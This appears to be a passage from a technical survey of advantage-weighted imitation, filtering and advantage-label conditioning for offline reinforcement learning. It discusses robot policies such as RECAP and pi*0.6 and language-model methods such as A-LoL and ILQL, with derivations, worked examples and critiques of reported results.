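Most implementations leave out Z(s). *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) shows that this leaves the target π* unchanged in every state but weights each state in proportion to Z(s). A state where all actions are equally good has Z = 1, while the four-action state has Z ≈ 2.3 at β = 1 and about 14 at β = 0.5. This weighting would not affect a network flexible enough to fit every state separately. A real network has to compromise between states,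 and it will favour those where the critic's estimates differ widely between actions, which is sensible if those differences are real.

Subtracting V(s) partly normalises the weights in each state. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an approximate normalisation, used because the exact normaliser, Z(s), is hard to calculate from recordings alone.

In the derivation, β depends on the limit ε, so a faithful implementation would keep adjusting it, but Peng and colleagues found that a constant works well enough. A constant β no longer guarantees any particular distance from μ, and its effect depends on the units of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore divide the advantages by a running estimate of their typical size, so that a given β has a similar effect in every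 task. In the racing simulator TORCS, plain imitation earned 2,710 points per episode. Weighted imitation earned 5,583 at β = 4, 6,832 at β = 2 and 9,492 at β = 1. They tried no lower temperature, so the experiment doesn't show where reducing β further would start to lower the score.

Small temperatures also produce enormous weights. At β = 0.1, an example with an advantage of +2 gets a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which can ruin an update. Peng and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, and this also limits the damage from any single action whose advantage is overestimated.

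### Why true advantages make reweighting safe

The exponential is the best weight for a given KL divergence, but many others also improve the policy. Let f be any function that is never negative and never falls as the advantage rises, and let the new policy be proportional to μ(a|s) f(A(s,a)). Its expected advantage in a state is

E_π[A] = E_μ[ A · f(A) ] / E_μ[ f(A) ].

Advantages average zero under μ, so the numerator is the covariance of A and f(A). To see that it can't be negative, draw two actions a and b independently from μ. Whichever has the higher advantage has at least as high an f, so

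( A(a) − A(b) ) · ( f(A(a)) − f(A(b)) ) ≥ 0.

The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the new policy's expected advantage is at least zero in every state. By the performance difference lemma, J(π) − J(μ) is a sum of these expected advantages over the states that π visits, so J(π) ≥ J(μ).

Frans, Park and colleagues (2025) prove the result in this general form in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, and Wang, Xiong and colleagues had earlier proved a closely related result. The general form covers clipped weights and filters as well as exponential weights. It holds in every state, including states that μ rarely visits, so it doesn't need a KL limit. With exact advantages, β could be arbitrarily small.

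The proof requires the true advantages, but training has only the critic's estimates, Â. Using these estimates changes the numerator to the covariance of A and f(Â). If the estimates rank the actions in each state correctly, f(Â) still rises with A and the guarantee holds, however inaccurate their values are, unless a filter discards every action in the state. Ranking errors can make the covariance negative, in which case the reweighted policy is worse than plain imitation.

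The critic's own scores can't be used to detect this. The same argument, with the estimated advantage Â in place of A, proves that reweighting can't lower the average *estimated* advantage. The critic's scores will therefore go up whether or not there is a real improvement. A later section reworks the four-action example with a wrong critic.

Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, account for the critic's uncertainty by multiplying each estimated advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²) before exponentiating it to get the weight. Here σ² is the variance of the estimate's error and τ² is the variance expected among true advantages. If the two variances are equal, an estimate of +2 is treated as +1. The method and its approximations improved overall performance in board games and simulated control. The derivation assumes that the critic's errors average to zero, which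 is doubtful for a critic that takes maxima over its own noisy estimates.

A team can also collect data with the new policy and reweight again. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, prove that repeating reward-weighted regression in this way reaches the best possible policy when no network approximation is involved. The proof requires positive rewards and an initial policy that gives every action some probability. The second condition is needed because reweighting cannot raise the probability of an action that the policy never takes.

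### Returns contain luck and critics contain errors

Because Peng and colleagues compute advantages from observed returns, an action gets a high weight if things happened to go well afterwards.

Wang, Novikov and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong at every temperature. A risky lever pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a steady lever always pays 0.9. Two thirds of the recorded pulls are of the risky lever. Its winning pulls return 1, so the exponential gives each of them more weight than a pull of the steady lever. The total weights of the risky and steady levers are in the ratio e^(1/β) + 1 to e^(0.9/β), so the risky lever always gets more than half the probability. At a temperature of β = 0.1 it gets 73%, up from 67% in the data, and the average payoff falls from 0.63 to 0.61. Weights based on the true Q values, 0.5 and 0.9, would give the steady lever 96% at the same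 temperature.

A critic that estimates Q(s,a) averages over the luck in individual returns. Nair and colleagues train one by temporal-difference learning and use Q(s,a) − V(s) in the exponential weight. They tested this method on the simulated runner with 15 expert demonstrations and 100 weaker attempts. The methods of Peng's and Xiong's teams, which use observed returns, learned about ten times more slowly than methods with a learned Q. Nair and colleagues also used their method on real robots to open drawers, turn a valve and move an object with a multi-fingered hand.

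The drawback of a Q critic is that its errors affect the example weights and, unlike luck, don't average out across similar examples.

Weighting by observed returns has a further problem when states never repeat. In *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) prove that if every recorded state appears with only one action, weighted imitation converges to a policy that copies the data. Each state then contributes a single term to the objective, exp(A/β) log π_θ(a|s). Giving the recorded action a probability of 1 maximises that term, whether the weight is 7 or 0.1.

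This applies to most robot data, because camera images almost never repeat exactly. Weighting can still work there because a network gives similar outputs for similar images, so a highly weighted action in one image outweighs a poor action in a similar one. This effect weakens with a very flexible network and long training.

Kozakowski and colleagues show the problem in a game where the player flips one bit at a time and scores a point for each 0 turned into a 1. Weighting by returns began to fail with 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 bits the trained policy barely managed to flip a single 0. Their method, which samples several actions for each recorded state and weights them by a Q critic, still worked well with 30 bits. The extra actions are plausible because they come from a stored copy of the policy that collected the data, though no such copy exists when the data came from people. However,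 no recorded outcome corrects the critic's scores for these extra actions.

### Filtering by advantage

A filter is the limiting case in which each example's weight is either 0 or 1. One way to reach this limit is to weight examples by an S-shaped function of the advantage and steepen it until it becomes a step at zero. Lowering β in the exponential weight instead moves the policy towards taking only the best recorded action. A filter keeps every action above its threshold and gives a slightly good action the same weight as an excellent one.

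Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested the filter and the exponential weight with the same critic. They estimated an action's advantage as its Q value minus the average Q value of several actions sampled from the policy being trained, so the threshold rises as the policy improves. On nine simulated control tasks, the filter scored higher on six and the exponential weight on three. The filter scored 860 against the exponential weight's 664 at swinging up a pole on a cart, and 412 against 586 at making a humanoid run. Plain imitation scored 386 and 382 on those tasks.

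They also tried a stricter filter, which requires an action to beat the highest of the sampled scores, because an average over few samples can make an action look better than it is. On the humanoid, this filter scored only 226, well below plain imitation. One reason may be that it discards too many examples. Another may be that a single overrated sample is enough to reject a good recorded action. The sampled actions need not be in the data, so the critic's errors about unseen actions can again affect training.

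Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Leftover Lunch*, apply advantage filtering to language models with a method called A-LoL. They treat a whole answer as one action:

1. Fine-tune a language model on the available answers to get a reference model.
2. Train a small value network on top of it to predict the average reward of the reference model's own answers to a prompt.
3. Subtract this prediction from the reward of each answer in the data, and discard the answers with a negative advantage.
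4. Train on the rest, weighting each answer by its advantage and by the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the reference model. They clip that ratio to prevent large changes.

The main test of A-LoL used a 7-billion-parameter model and conversations in which people had marked the better of two answers. The filter discarded about a third of the preferred answers. A separate, larger reward model then scored answers to new prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the preferred answers scored 51.9, training weighted by the raw reward scored 55.1, and A-LoL scored 57.3. Human judges also compared A-LoL's answers with the preferred answers in the test data, and found them more helpful in 53.5% of 127 cases and less helpful in 30.7%. On safety, A-LoL won 46.7% and lost 24.4% of only 45 cases. The human judgements are the most useful part of this evidence because two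 reward models trained on similar preferences may share mistakes.

In another experiment, they trained one chatbot on 88,000 upvoted Reddit replies and another on 87,000 downvoted ones. The reward was the sum of five automatic scores, including fluency, safety and predicted upvotes. The filter discarded 36% of the upvoted replies and 48% of the downvoted ones. The chatbot trained on downvoted replies reached a reward of 3.14, almost the same as the 3.15 of the one trained on upvoted replies, and above the 2.95 from ordinary fine-tuning on upvoted data. However, they used the same five scores to select the training examples and to evaluate the chatbots. The experiment therefore shows that poor data contains many replies that score highly on those measures, but it doesn't show that people would like the chatbot.

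### Filtering by raw score

A simpler filter needs no critic: keep the episodes with good outcomes and imitate those. When the outcome is only success or failure, this gives the policy

π(a|s) = μ(a|s) Q(s,a) / V(s),

because Q(s,a) is the chance that an episode with that action succeeds. The weight rises with the true advantage, so the lemma applies. In the earlier shirt example, the hem grip goes from 75% to 87.5% and the chance of a good fold from 0.6 to 0.65.

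*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) shows that imitating only successes exactly solves a constrained problem like the one above, with distance measured by χ² divergence instead of KL. How far the policy moves depends on how much the choice of action influenced success in the data. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that this update is the same as that of the older reward-weighted regression when rewards are positive and the initial policy gives every action some probability.

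If success depends mostly on luck, Q(s,a) is nearly the same for every action, so this filter hardly changes the policy. It has no β that could be lowered to make the change larger.

With graded scores, a filter can also favour the wrong action. It in effect weights each action by the probability that its score clears the threshold, which doesn't always rise with the action's expected score. In the lever example, keeping only payoffs of 1 would discard every pull of the better lever.

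Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, compared such filters with critics on 4 million Reddit comments. Their method, ILQL, applies the expectile loss from implicit Q-learning to a language model, with a small conservative penalty. During generation, ILQL adds a multiple of each token's estimated advantage to its log-probability, which produces the distribution μ exp(A/β)/Z without weighted imitation. They chose this partly because weighted imitation from the same critic was far more sensitive to its settings. They also tested a simpler critic, called single-step, that estimates the value of the behaviour policy.

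The toxicity reward was 0 for a harmless comment, −5 for a moderately toxic one and −10 for a toxic one. The upvote reward was 10 for a comment with a positive vote count and 0 otherwise. Some models trained on real votes and others on the predictions of a vote model. The same vote model scored all the upvote results.

| Training method | Toxicity | Upvotes, trained on real votes | Upvotes, trained on predicted votes |
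|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate everything | −3.51 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Imitate only good outcomes | −0.74 | 7.06 | 7.86 |
| Single-step critic | 0.0 | 6.23 | 10.0 |
| ILQL | 0.0 | 9.83 | 10.0 |

The filter helped on every reward but always fell short of ILQL. A comment can attract upvotes because of when it appeared or who happened to read it, and the filter imitates it anyway. A critic can average out this luck over many similar comments, but with real votes the single-step critic still did worse than the filter. It got a perfect score with the smoother predicted votes. The methods also differ in more than their scores, because ILQL steers the model as it writes and the filter only selects its training data.

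The perfect scores are somewhat suspect because the same vote model supplied the reward and graded the result in the last column. Snell and colleagues ran the toxicity filter on comments from the two ILQL models trained for upvotes. Both models scored −5.00 with no measurable spread, which suggests that the filter rated almost every comment as moderately toxic.

In a task where a model asks questions about a hidden image, filtering did as well as ILQL under the original reward because the recorded dialogues were already close to optimal. When the reward also penalised questions that produce a yes or no, filtering scored −7.48, below ILQL's −5.57. Few recorded dialogues were good from start to finish under the new reward, but many contained some good questions. A critic can assign credit to those questions even when the rest of the dialogue was poor.

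### Weighting and filtering in 2026

Filtering has also been applied to policies learned from video. *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (Ki, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on videos without action labels to represent each change between frames as a "latent action". A decoder trained on a few labelled examples converts these into movements. Many latent actions are only meaningful in the states where they were observed. When the researchers transferred them to other states, their search found no adequate physical movement for 73% of them. A policy that maximises the critic's score can therefore choose changes that no movement can produce. Their method uses the critic only to filter observed latent actions. It had the highest success rate among methods of this type on all five visual manipulation tasks in one benchmark.

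Their analysis also shows that in weighted imitation, the ideal policy π* stays within the data, but the network trained to resemble it may not. If half the good recordings go left around an obstacle and half go right, a policy that outputs a single bell curve will centre it on the obstacle. Ki and colleagues use a flow policy, which can represent separate clusters of actions.

Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs*, weight a robot's practice with two critics instead of one. The viability critic predicts the probability p that the robot will succeed. The efficiency critic learns from successful episodes only and predicts how many steps remain. Each gives an advantage for a step: A_v is the change in predicted viability (on the logit scale, log(p/(1 − p))), and A_e is positive if the robot progressed faster than expected.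 The weight is

g = 1 + tanh( (1 − p) A_v + p A_e ).

The weight favours actions that keep success possible when success is in doubt, and faster actions when success is likely. The tanh function lies between −1 and 1, so the weight is always between 0 and 2. Training then rescales the weights to average 1. Practice episodes that end in failure get a weight of zero, although the viability critic still learns from them.

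People sometimes took over from the robot during practice. When such an episode succeeded, crediting every step would have rewarded the mistake that made the person step in. Fang and colleagues therefore applied the outcome label only to the robot's actions after the last intervention.

The experiments used 50 trials on each of three two-armed tasks: filling and closing a pencil pouch, opening a paper bag to insert a bottle, and packing a snack bag. The starting policy succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. After one round of practice, with the same training budget for every method, the weighted policy reached 60%, 78% and 22%. The headline results of 92%, 88% and 38% are for the best checkpoint after further rounds, so they also reflect more data. Using the viability critic alone beat filtering by a single critic's advantages on all three tasks. The two methods also treated interventions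 differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of gradual weights. Adding the efficiency critic shortened successful attempts on every task.

Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes a winning entry in the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge, a garment-folding competition for two-armed robots. The method applies the weights when choosing training examples and leaves the loss alone:

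P(choose frame i) ∝ exp( clip(Aᵢ, −2, 2) ).

On average this is equivalent to weighting the loss, but it saves computation. With a weighted loss, a frame with a tiny weight takes as much memory and processing as any other but contributes almost nothing. Because of the clipping, the best frames are at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely to appear as the worst.

The critic in this system is part of the same network as the policy, so it trains on the same frames, which are sampled by advantage. Without a correction, it would train on too many good actions and overestimate the chance of success. Larchenko therefore weights each frame in the critic's loss in inverse proportion to its chance of selection.

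The competition counted a fold as a success only if every geometric condition, such as the two sleeves being close together, held at the end. Larchenko used the same conditions to reward partial progress, but withdrew all those rewards if the episode failed. A policy therefore got no net reward for completing the easy steps without finishing the fold.

Larchenko argues that reweighting methods suit robot policies because valid movements are a tiny fraction of all possible outputs. Training that pushes a policy away from bad actions mostly pushes it towards invalid ones, while reweighting only shifts probability between actions the policy already produces. Reweighting is therefore poor at discovering new behaviour, and Larchenko calls the choice a subjective bet. Larchenko's entry came first of 62 teams, with 79.63% of folds successful and a lead of 6.1 percentage points, and later came second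 on real robots. The entry also fed the advantage to the policy as an input and chose among several candidate actions, and Larchenko ran few formal ablations, so we can't tell from the ranking how much of the success came from weighting.

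## Conditioning the policy on an advantage label

Weighting and filtering both limit what a policy learns from poor examples. Advantage conditioning trains on every example at full weight and adds a good or bad label to the policy's input. The loss is the same as in plain imitation learning, so the method suits large robot policies for which the usual reinforcement learning updates are awkward to apply.

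### From requested returns to advantage labels

Early versions conditioned the policy on the return instead of the advantage. In 2019 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed "upside-down" reinforcement learning, and Aviral Kumar, Xue Bin Peng and Sergey Levine proposed reward-conditioned policies. A return-conditioned policy receives a state and a return, and learns to output the action that led from that state to that return in the recordings. This reverses the task of a critic, which predicts the return from an action. To use the policy, an operator inputs a high return.

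With unlimited data, Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training produces:

π(a|s,R) = μ(a|s) P(R|s,a) / P(R|s),

where P(R|s,a) is the chance of collecting exactly R after taking action *a*. Asking for R therefore favours actions that often produce R, and these need not be the actions with the best average.

The two levers from the previous section show the problem. The risky lever gives 1 or 0 with equal probability and accounts for two thirds of the recorded pulls, while the steady lever always gives 0.9. A policy asked for a return of 1 always pulls the risky lever, because the steady one has never given 1, and it gets 0.5 on average. If asked for 0.9, it pulls the steady lever and gets 0.9, which is more than it averages when asked for 1. Two papers from 2022 examine this weakness: *When Does Return-Conditioned Supervised Learning Work for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, by David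 Brandfonbrener and colleagues, and *You Can't Count on Luck*, by Keiran Paster and colleagues.

Advantage labels solve the problem if each lever's advantage is averaged over many outcomes. The average payoff in the recordings is about 0.63, so the risky lever has an advantage of −0.13 and the steady lever +0.27. Only steady pulls get the good label, so the policy learns to pull the steady lever every time.

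Many systems, however, estimate the advantage from a single outcome, as R − V(s). A winning pull of the risky lever then gets +0.37, more than the steady lever's +0.27. With a threshold of zero, winning risky pulls and steady pulls each make up half of the good examples, so the policy earns 0.70, still more than the 0.63 in the data. But when the advantage estimate is noisy, a stricter threshold can select for luck. If the designers raise the threshold until only the best third of pulls count as good, only winning risky pulls remain, and the policy earns 0.5.

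### Strengthening the label with guidance

Frans and colleagues, whose improvement proof appeared in the previous section, also found a way to strengthen the label's effect after training. Suppose the chance that an action gets the good label, P(good|s,a), rises with its advantage. Bayes' rule gives the labelled policy:

π(a|s,good) = μ(a|s) P(good|s,a) / P(good|s).

Rearranging it gives

P(good|s,a) = P(good|s) · π(a|s,good) / μ(a|s).

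The factor P(good|s) is the same for every action in the state. So the ratio of the labelled policy to the unlabelled one can stand in for the probability that an action is good, and no separate network has to predict that probability. Raising the ratio to a power w, the guidance strength, gives a family of policies:

π_w(a|s) ∝ μ(a|s) · ( π(a|s,good) / μ(a|s) )^w.

At w = 0 the policy imitates all the data, and at w = 1 it is the ordinary policy conditioned on the "good" label. Larger values exaggerate the difference between the two. The improvement guarantee holds for every w ≥ 0 if the advantages are exact, because P(good|s,a)^w never decreases as the advantage increases. If P(good|s,a) is proportional to exp(A), w is equivalent to 1/β in advantage weighting.

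The shirt example shows how guidance affects a critic's errors. In that example, 75% of grips are at the hem, and 70% of those produce good folds. The other 25% are at the middle, and 30% of those produce good folds. Suppose a noisy but useful critic labels 60% of the hem grips and 20% of the middle grips good, while a misleading critic labels 40% of the hem grips and 60% of the middle grips good.

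| Guidance strength | Useful critic: hem grips | Useful critic: good folds | Misleading critic: hem grips | Misleading critic: good folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0 | 75% | 60% | 75% | 60% |
| w = 1 | 90% | 66% | 67% | 57% |
| w = 3 | 99% | 70% | 47% | 49% |

Guidance removes the effect of random labelling errors and amplifies the effect of systematic ones.

Many current robot policies produce a movement by starting from random noise and reshaping it in several small steps. At each step, a network outputs a velocity v, the direction in which to change the unfinished action. For these flow policies, guidance is one line of arithmetic:

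v = v(no label) + w · ( v(good) − v(no label) ).

A single network can predict both velocities if it is sometimes trained without the label. Frans and colleagues hide the label for 10% of examples. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, comes from image generation.

Frans and colleagues condition the policy on a label instead of following the gradient of a network trained to predict whether an action is good. They do so partly because such gradients can behave like adversarial attacks on the predictor, especially for actions outside the data. With labels, the critic scores only recorded actions. Strong guidance weakens that protection because it extrapolates beyond both policies the network learned. Amin and colleagues found that high guidance settings push actions to the edge of what their policy had learned and can produce overly aggressive motions.

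An engineer can change w without retraining, whereas β in a weighted method is fixed once training starts. In one set of experiments, Frans and colleagues conditioned the policy on a goal, without a critic, and compared w = 3 with ordinary goal-conditioned imitation (w = 1). Success rose from 4% to 30% in the largest point-navigation maze and from 13% to 37% at moving a cube using camera images. Success rates rose or stayed about the same on most of the 24 tasks but fell slightly on some, such as a maze with teleporters, where success dropped from 46% to 41%.

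In their experiments with a critic, Frans and colleagues labelled an action good whenever its estimated advantage was at least zero, so P(good|s,a) is either 0 or 1. Raising 0 or 1 to a positive power changes nothing, so every w above zero should in theory give the same policy. Yet varying w still improved performance. One likely reason is that a network blends similar states, so the label it learns for any one action is less than certain. The theory also assumes that the policy samples exactly from π_w. The guarantee therefore doesn't strictly cover guidance in practice, and they tested guidance only in simulation.

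### How π*0.6 trains on its own experience

The best-known use of advantage labels on real robots is π*0.6, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy built on a model pretrained on images and text. Amin and colleagues call their training method RECAP. It works as follows:

1. Pretrain a critic, then a policy with advantage labels, on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots.
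2. Fine-tune the policy on demonstrations of one task, with every label set to positive.
3. Run the policy on real robots. People record whether each episode succeeded, and in some episodes an expert takes over to correct a mistake.
4. Fine-tune the pretrained critic on all the data for that task so far.
5. Label the data with the new critic, fine-tune the pretrained policy on them, and go back to step 3 if another round seems worthwhile.

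The critic sees the same camera images and instructions as the policy but has a smaller backbone, with 670 million parameters against the policy's 4 billion. It sorts the possible returns into 201 bins. Because the reward mostly counts steps, Amin and colleagues divide each task's values by its maximum episode length, so that they run from −1 to 0 in every task. Since the critic learns only V, training estimates a recorded action's advantage by comparing two moments in the same episode:

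A = (rewards over the next 50 steps) + V(state 50 steps later) − V(state now).

The advantage formula covers about one second of movement at the robot's 50 commands per second. The critic averages out luck after that second, but luck within it still raises or lowers the action's advantage. The formula also bootstraps from the critic's estimate of the state reached at the end of that second, so movements that lead to a state the critic overrates can get the positive label.

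Pretraining uses the full observed return minus V, the single-outcome estimate from the lever example. This estimate is noisier but needs only one critic evaluation per example, and Amin and colleagues found that it works well on large, varied data.

The label is plain text. The policy first predicts its next subtask in words, such as picking up the coffee cup. The label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", comes after the subtask and before the movement, so it affects only the movement. Training omits the label 30% of the time to allow guidance. By default the robots run at w = 1, and Amin and colleagues use moderate guidance, between 1.5 and 2.5, only where it helps. The critic never runs on the robot. In the paper's version for the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Amin and colleagues say the critic adds 5–10% to training time.

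Two choices limit the critic's influence. First, every human correction gets the positive label, whatever the critic's estimate. This assumes that experts always correct well, since the critic can't give a bad correction the negative label. The 2026 version acknowledges that experts can't guarantee the best behaviour and that taking over can disrupt the task. The team relies on corrections to fix large mistakes, and on the robot's own episodes to refine details such as speed.

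Second, each round starts again from the pretrained policy and critic, because Amin and colleagues found that this prevents drift over several rounds. Bad behaviour from an earlier round therefore doesn't carry over in the policy's weights, though it can through the data if the new critic labels it positive.

### Which actions count as positive

The threshold determines how selective the positive label is, and accounts of RECAP differ on how to set it. The main text of both versions sets each task's threshold at the 30th percentile of the critic's predicted values. Taken literally, that rule compares an advantage with a value. Since the values run from −1 to 0, the threshold would be well below zero and nearly every action would count as positive.

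The appendix to the November 2025 version gives a more plausible rule. In pretraining, Amin and colleagues choose the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data is labelled positive. In later rounds, they aim for a positive label on about 40% of the robot's own data. For T-shirts and shorts, where the starting policy was reliable but slow, they aim for only 10%.

Other teams have interpreted the rule in opposite ways. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) labelled the top 70% of actions positive when imitating RECAP, while *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) labelled 30% positive.

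The difference matters because the share of actions labelled positive limits how far the policy can move from its data. At w = 1, the label multiplies an action's probability by P(good|s,a)/P(good|s), which can't exceed 1/P(good|s). If 30% of the actions in a state are positive, no action becomes more than 3.3 times as likely, and the KL divergence from the behaviour policy is at most log(1/0.3), or about 1.2. The KL limit is 0.36 at 70% and 2.3 at 10%. Designers can therefore use the share to roughly control how hard the policy optimises against the critic. The control is only rough because they set the share over a whole task, and the limit is looser in states where positive labels are rare. Guidance above w = 1 removes this limit.

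Fixing the share of positive labels also takes no account of how good the data are. Most demonstrated actions still get the negative label even when nearly all the demonstrations are excellent, and 40% of the policy's actions still get the positive label even when it fails at almost everything. The 2026 version says that the threshold and the treatment of corrections worked well in practice but may not be the best choices.

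### What π*0.6 achieved

Amin and colleagues measured success and throughput (successful completions per hour). They compared the final policies with the starting policies from step 2, which had learned the task from demonstrations alone.

| Task | Robot episodes collected | Change from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 autonomous in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50% |
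| Eleven types of laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 450 autonomous, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Double espresso | 414 autonomous, 429 with corrections, in one round | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Cardboard boxes | 600 autonomous and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled after a drop in the first round |

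Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. In separate long runs, one robot made espresso for 13 hours and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. A round of training took about 200 GPU-hours on average, which is modest for a model of this size.

These gains reflect several changes, because the final policies had more data than the starting policies and, on three of the four tasks, expert corrections too. The T-shirt task gives the cleanest evidence, since it used no corrections. When Amin and colleagues trained a policy for that task without the autonomous episodes, it performed worse. Their final policy also beat advantage weighting and PPO on the same data, which a later section examines. They didn't report results for a policy that imitated all the same robot data without labels, which would have shown how much the labels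 contribute.

The experiment with the stricter collar rule tested whether training could remove a specific fault. Each trial began with a T-shirt flat in a position from which the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 episodes, the policy succeeded 97% of the time. Both versions attribute this result to autonomous data alone. However, the appendix to the 2025 version lists about 1,000 autonomous episodes for this experiment and another 658 with corrections. If training used those corrections, experts were demonstrating how to avoid the fault, and their actions automatically got the positive label. The 97% would then be weaker evidence that a critic's labels can remove a fault by themselves.

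An open reproduction of RECAP includes the missing control, on a smaller scale. It used a simulated humanoid robot that bends down to pick up an object, and 500 practice episodes, of which 64% were failures. A policy trained with advantage labels succeeded in 30.8% of 500 trials under the positive label, while a policy that imitated the same episodes without labels succeeded in 18.2%. The labels helped, although the comparison covers one task and one training run. Yet both policies did worse than the policy that had collected the episodes, which succeeded 36.0% of the time. In theory, imitation without labels should match that policy and the positive label should improve on it, so something else in the training must have reduced success by more than the labels raised it.

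### Wrong labels and ignored labels

Wang, Qiu and colleagues identify two ways advantage conditioning can fail. The labels can be wrong, or they can have no effect on the policy's actions. They tested a fix for each problem on two tasks, stacking three bowls and hanging a key on a hook. They trained each policy on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 in which the operator deliberately fumbled and recovered.

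They replaced the thresholded critic with a classifier to produce the labels. The classifier receives two frames from a demonstration and predicts whether the second came more than 30 frames after the first. It labels a moment in the policy's training data by comparing it with the moment 50 frames earlier. The label is positive if the scene looks sufficiently further along. The classifier is trained only on clean demonstrations, so it learns to measure progress without any labelled failures.

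On bowl-stacking episodes that people had annotated frame by frame, the classifier correctly labelled 79.2% of the good frames as positive, and the RECAP-style critic 71.1%. For both, about 98% of the frames labelled positive were good. But the annotators marked only the 20 or 30 frames after each slip as bad, so nearly all frames counted as good. The critic's threshold is designed to label 70% of frames positive, so it has to miss many good frames however accurate the critic is. Part of the classifier's lead may therefore come from that threshold.

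To keep the policy from ignoring the label, Wang, Qiu and colleagues feed it into every layer of the module that generates movements, where it rescales the layer's internal signals. A text label has to pass through the large vision-language model before it reaches this smaller module. To measure the label's effect, they hold the camera image and the unfinished action fixed, change only the label, and check whether the predicted movement shifts in a consistent direction. With the text label, the shift was weak and inconsistent. Feeding the label into every layer gave the most consistent shift of the methods they tried.

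Each policy then had 30 trials per task on real robots:

| Source of labels | How the label enters | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain imitation of the same data) | – | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| RECAP-style critic | Text | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Critic that predicts progress within each stage | Text | 56.7% | 33.3% |
| Classifier | Text | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| Classifier | Every layer, by rescaling | 90.0% | 56.7% |

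The full method beat the strongest earlier method by 90.0% to 56.7% on bowls and 56.7% to 33.3% on keys. The 95% confidence intervals for bowls (74–97% and 39–73%) just avoid overlapping, but those for keys (39–73% and 19–51%) overlap, so the gain on keys is less certain. The differences between neighbouring rows are even smaller, and Wang, Qiu and colleagues say their results don't establish that each remedy helps independently.

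A further test compared the two sources of labels on opening a wardrobe door, with 50 trials per policy and the label fed into every layer of both policies. The policy trained with the classifier's labels succeeded in 86% of trials, against 64% for the one trained with the RECAP-style critic's, which is better evidence that the source of the labels matters. However, the classifier labelled only about 4–6% of the training frames negative, while the critic labelled roughly 30% negative, so a more lenient threshold for the critic might have closed part of the gap.

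O'Mahoney and Havoutis blame the reward instead. When the reward only counts steps and final failures, a critic gives similar values to a firm grasp and a precarious one if both appear equally far into the task. They keep RECAP's penalty for a failed episode but replace its constant per-step penalty with one that grows as the scene departs from the demonstrations in the policy's original training data. An image encoder turns each camera frame into a vector, and the per-step penalty is the average distance from that vector to those of the ten most similar frames in the training data.

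On real robots, the base policy unplugged an Ethernet cable in 46% of trials, compared with 72% with RECAP-style rewards and 87% with the distance reward. Each figure comes from 50 trials, although 87% of 50 is not a whole number. At that sample size, the 15-point gap between the two rewards could be chance. Success rates for removing a pen lid were 42%, 48% and 52%, which O'Mahoney and Havoutis treat as a tie between the two rewards. Failures with the cable are easy to see, but the lid usually slips out of a grasp that looks correct.

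The distance reward adds a new risk of exploitation, because a policy could increase its reward by staying in familiar states without finishing the task. The distance reward would also penalise a successful but unusual recovery. O'Mahoney and Havoutis rely on the failure penalty to prevent exploitation, but they didn't test what happens without that penalty.

In their simulations, advantage conditioning with either reward also lowered success on some altered tasks, which the ordinary benchmark didn't show. On the ordinary version, success barely changed, from 94.8% to 95.0% with RECAP-style rewards and 96.2% with the distance reward. When the researchers moved the camera, success rose from 41.5% to 61.9% and 66.7% respectively. But it fell from 77.8% to 64.0% with both rewards when they rearranged the objects, and from 76.6% to about 65% when they reworded the instructions. They suggest that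 the last two changes leave the scene looking familiar while altering what the robot should do, so neither reward can separate success from failure early on.

### The behaviour stored under the negative label

A policy conditioned on an advantage label learns to imitate bad examples as thoroughly as good ones. The negative label lets the policy tell them apart, but conditioning on that label can also produce the bad behaviour. The same issue arises for language models pretrained on text with quality labels.

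How bad that behaviour is depends on how the designers divide the data. True advantages average zero over the behaviour policy's actions, so in any state

P(good|s) · E[A|good] + P(bad|s) · E[A|bad] = 0.

If 10% of actions are positive, the negative ones are on average only a ninth as bad as the positive ones are good, so the negative label produces nearly ordinary behaviour. If 95% are positive, the remaining 5% are on average 19 times as bad as the rest are good. The classifier of Wang, Qiu and colleagues produced roughly this second split, and their network is also designed to respond strongly to the label. In a policy like theirs, the negative label should therefore produce unusually distinct bad behaviour, mainly fumbles and stalls because the training data contained no failed episodes.

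Guidance can make the bad mode worse. In the shirt example with the useful critic, conditioning on the negative label lowers the chance of a good fold from 60% to 54%, and guidance of w = 3 towards that label lowers it to 41%.

*Failing Forward* (2026) describes a VLA that uses learned bad behaviour on purpose. Its failure generator steers the robot's actions away from likely failures while the robot runs. Reversing the sign of the guidance would steer the robot towards those failures.

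There is very little evidence on what a policy does under the negative label. Amin and colleagues report robot results only under the positive label, as do O'Mahoney and Havoutis. Wang, Qiu and colleagues measured how the label changes predicted movements, but also ran their robots only under the positive label.

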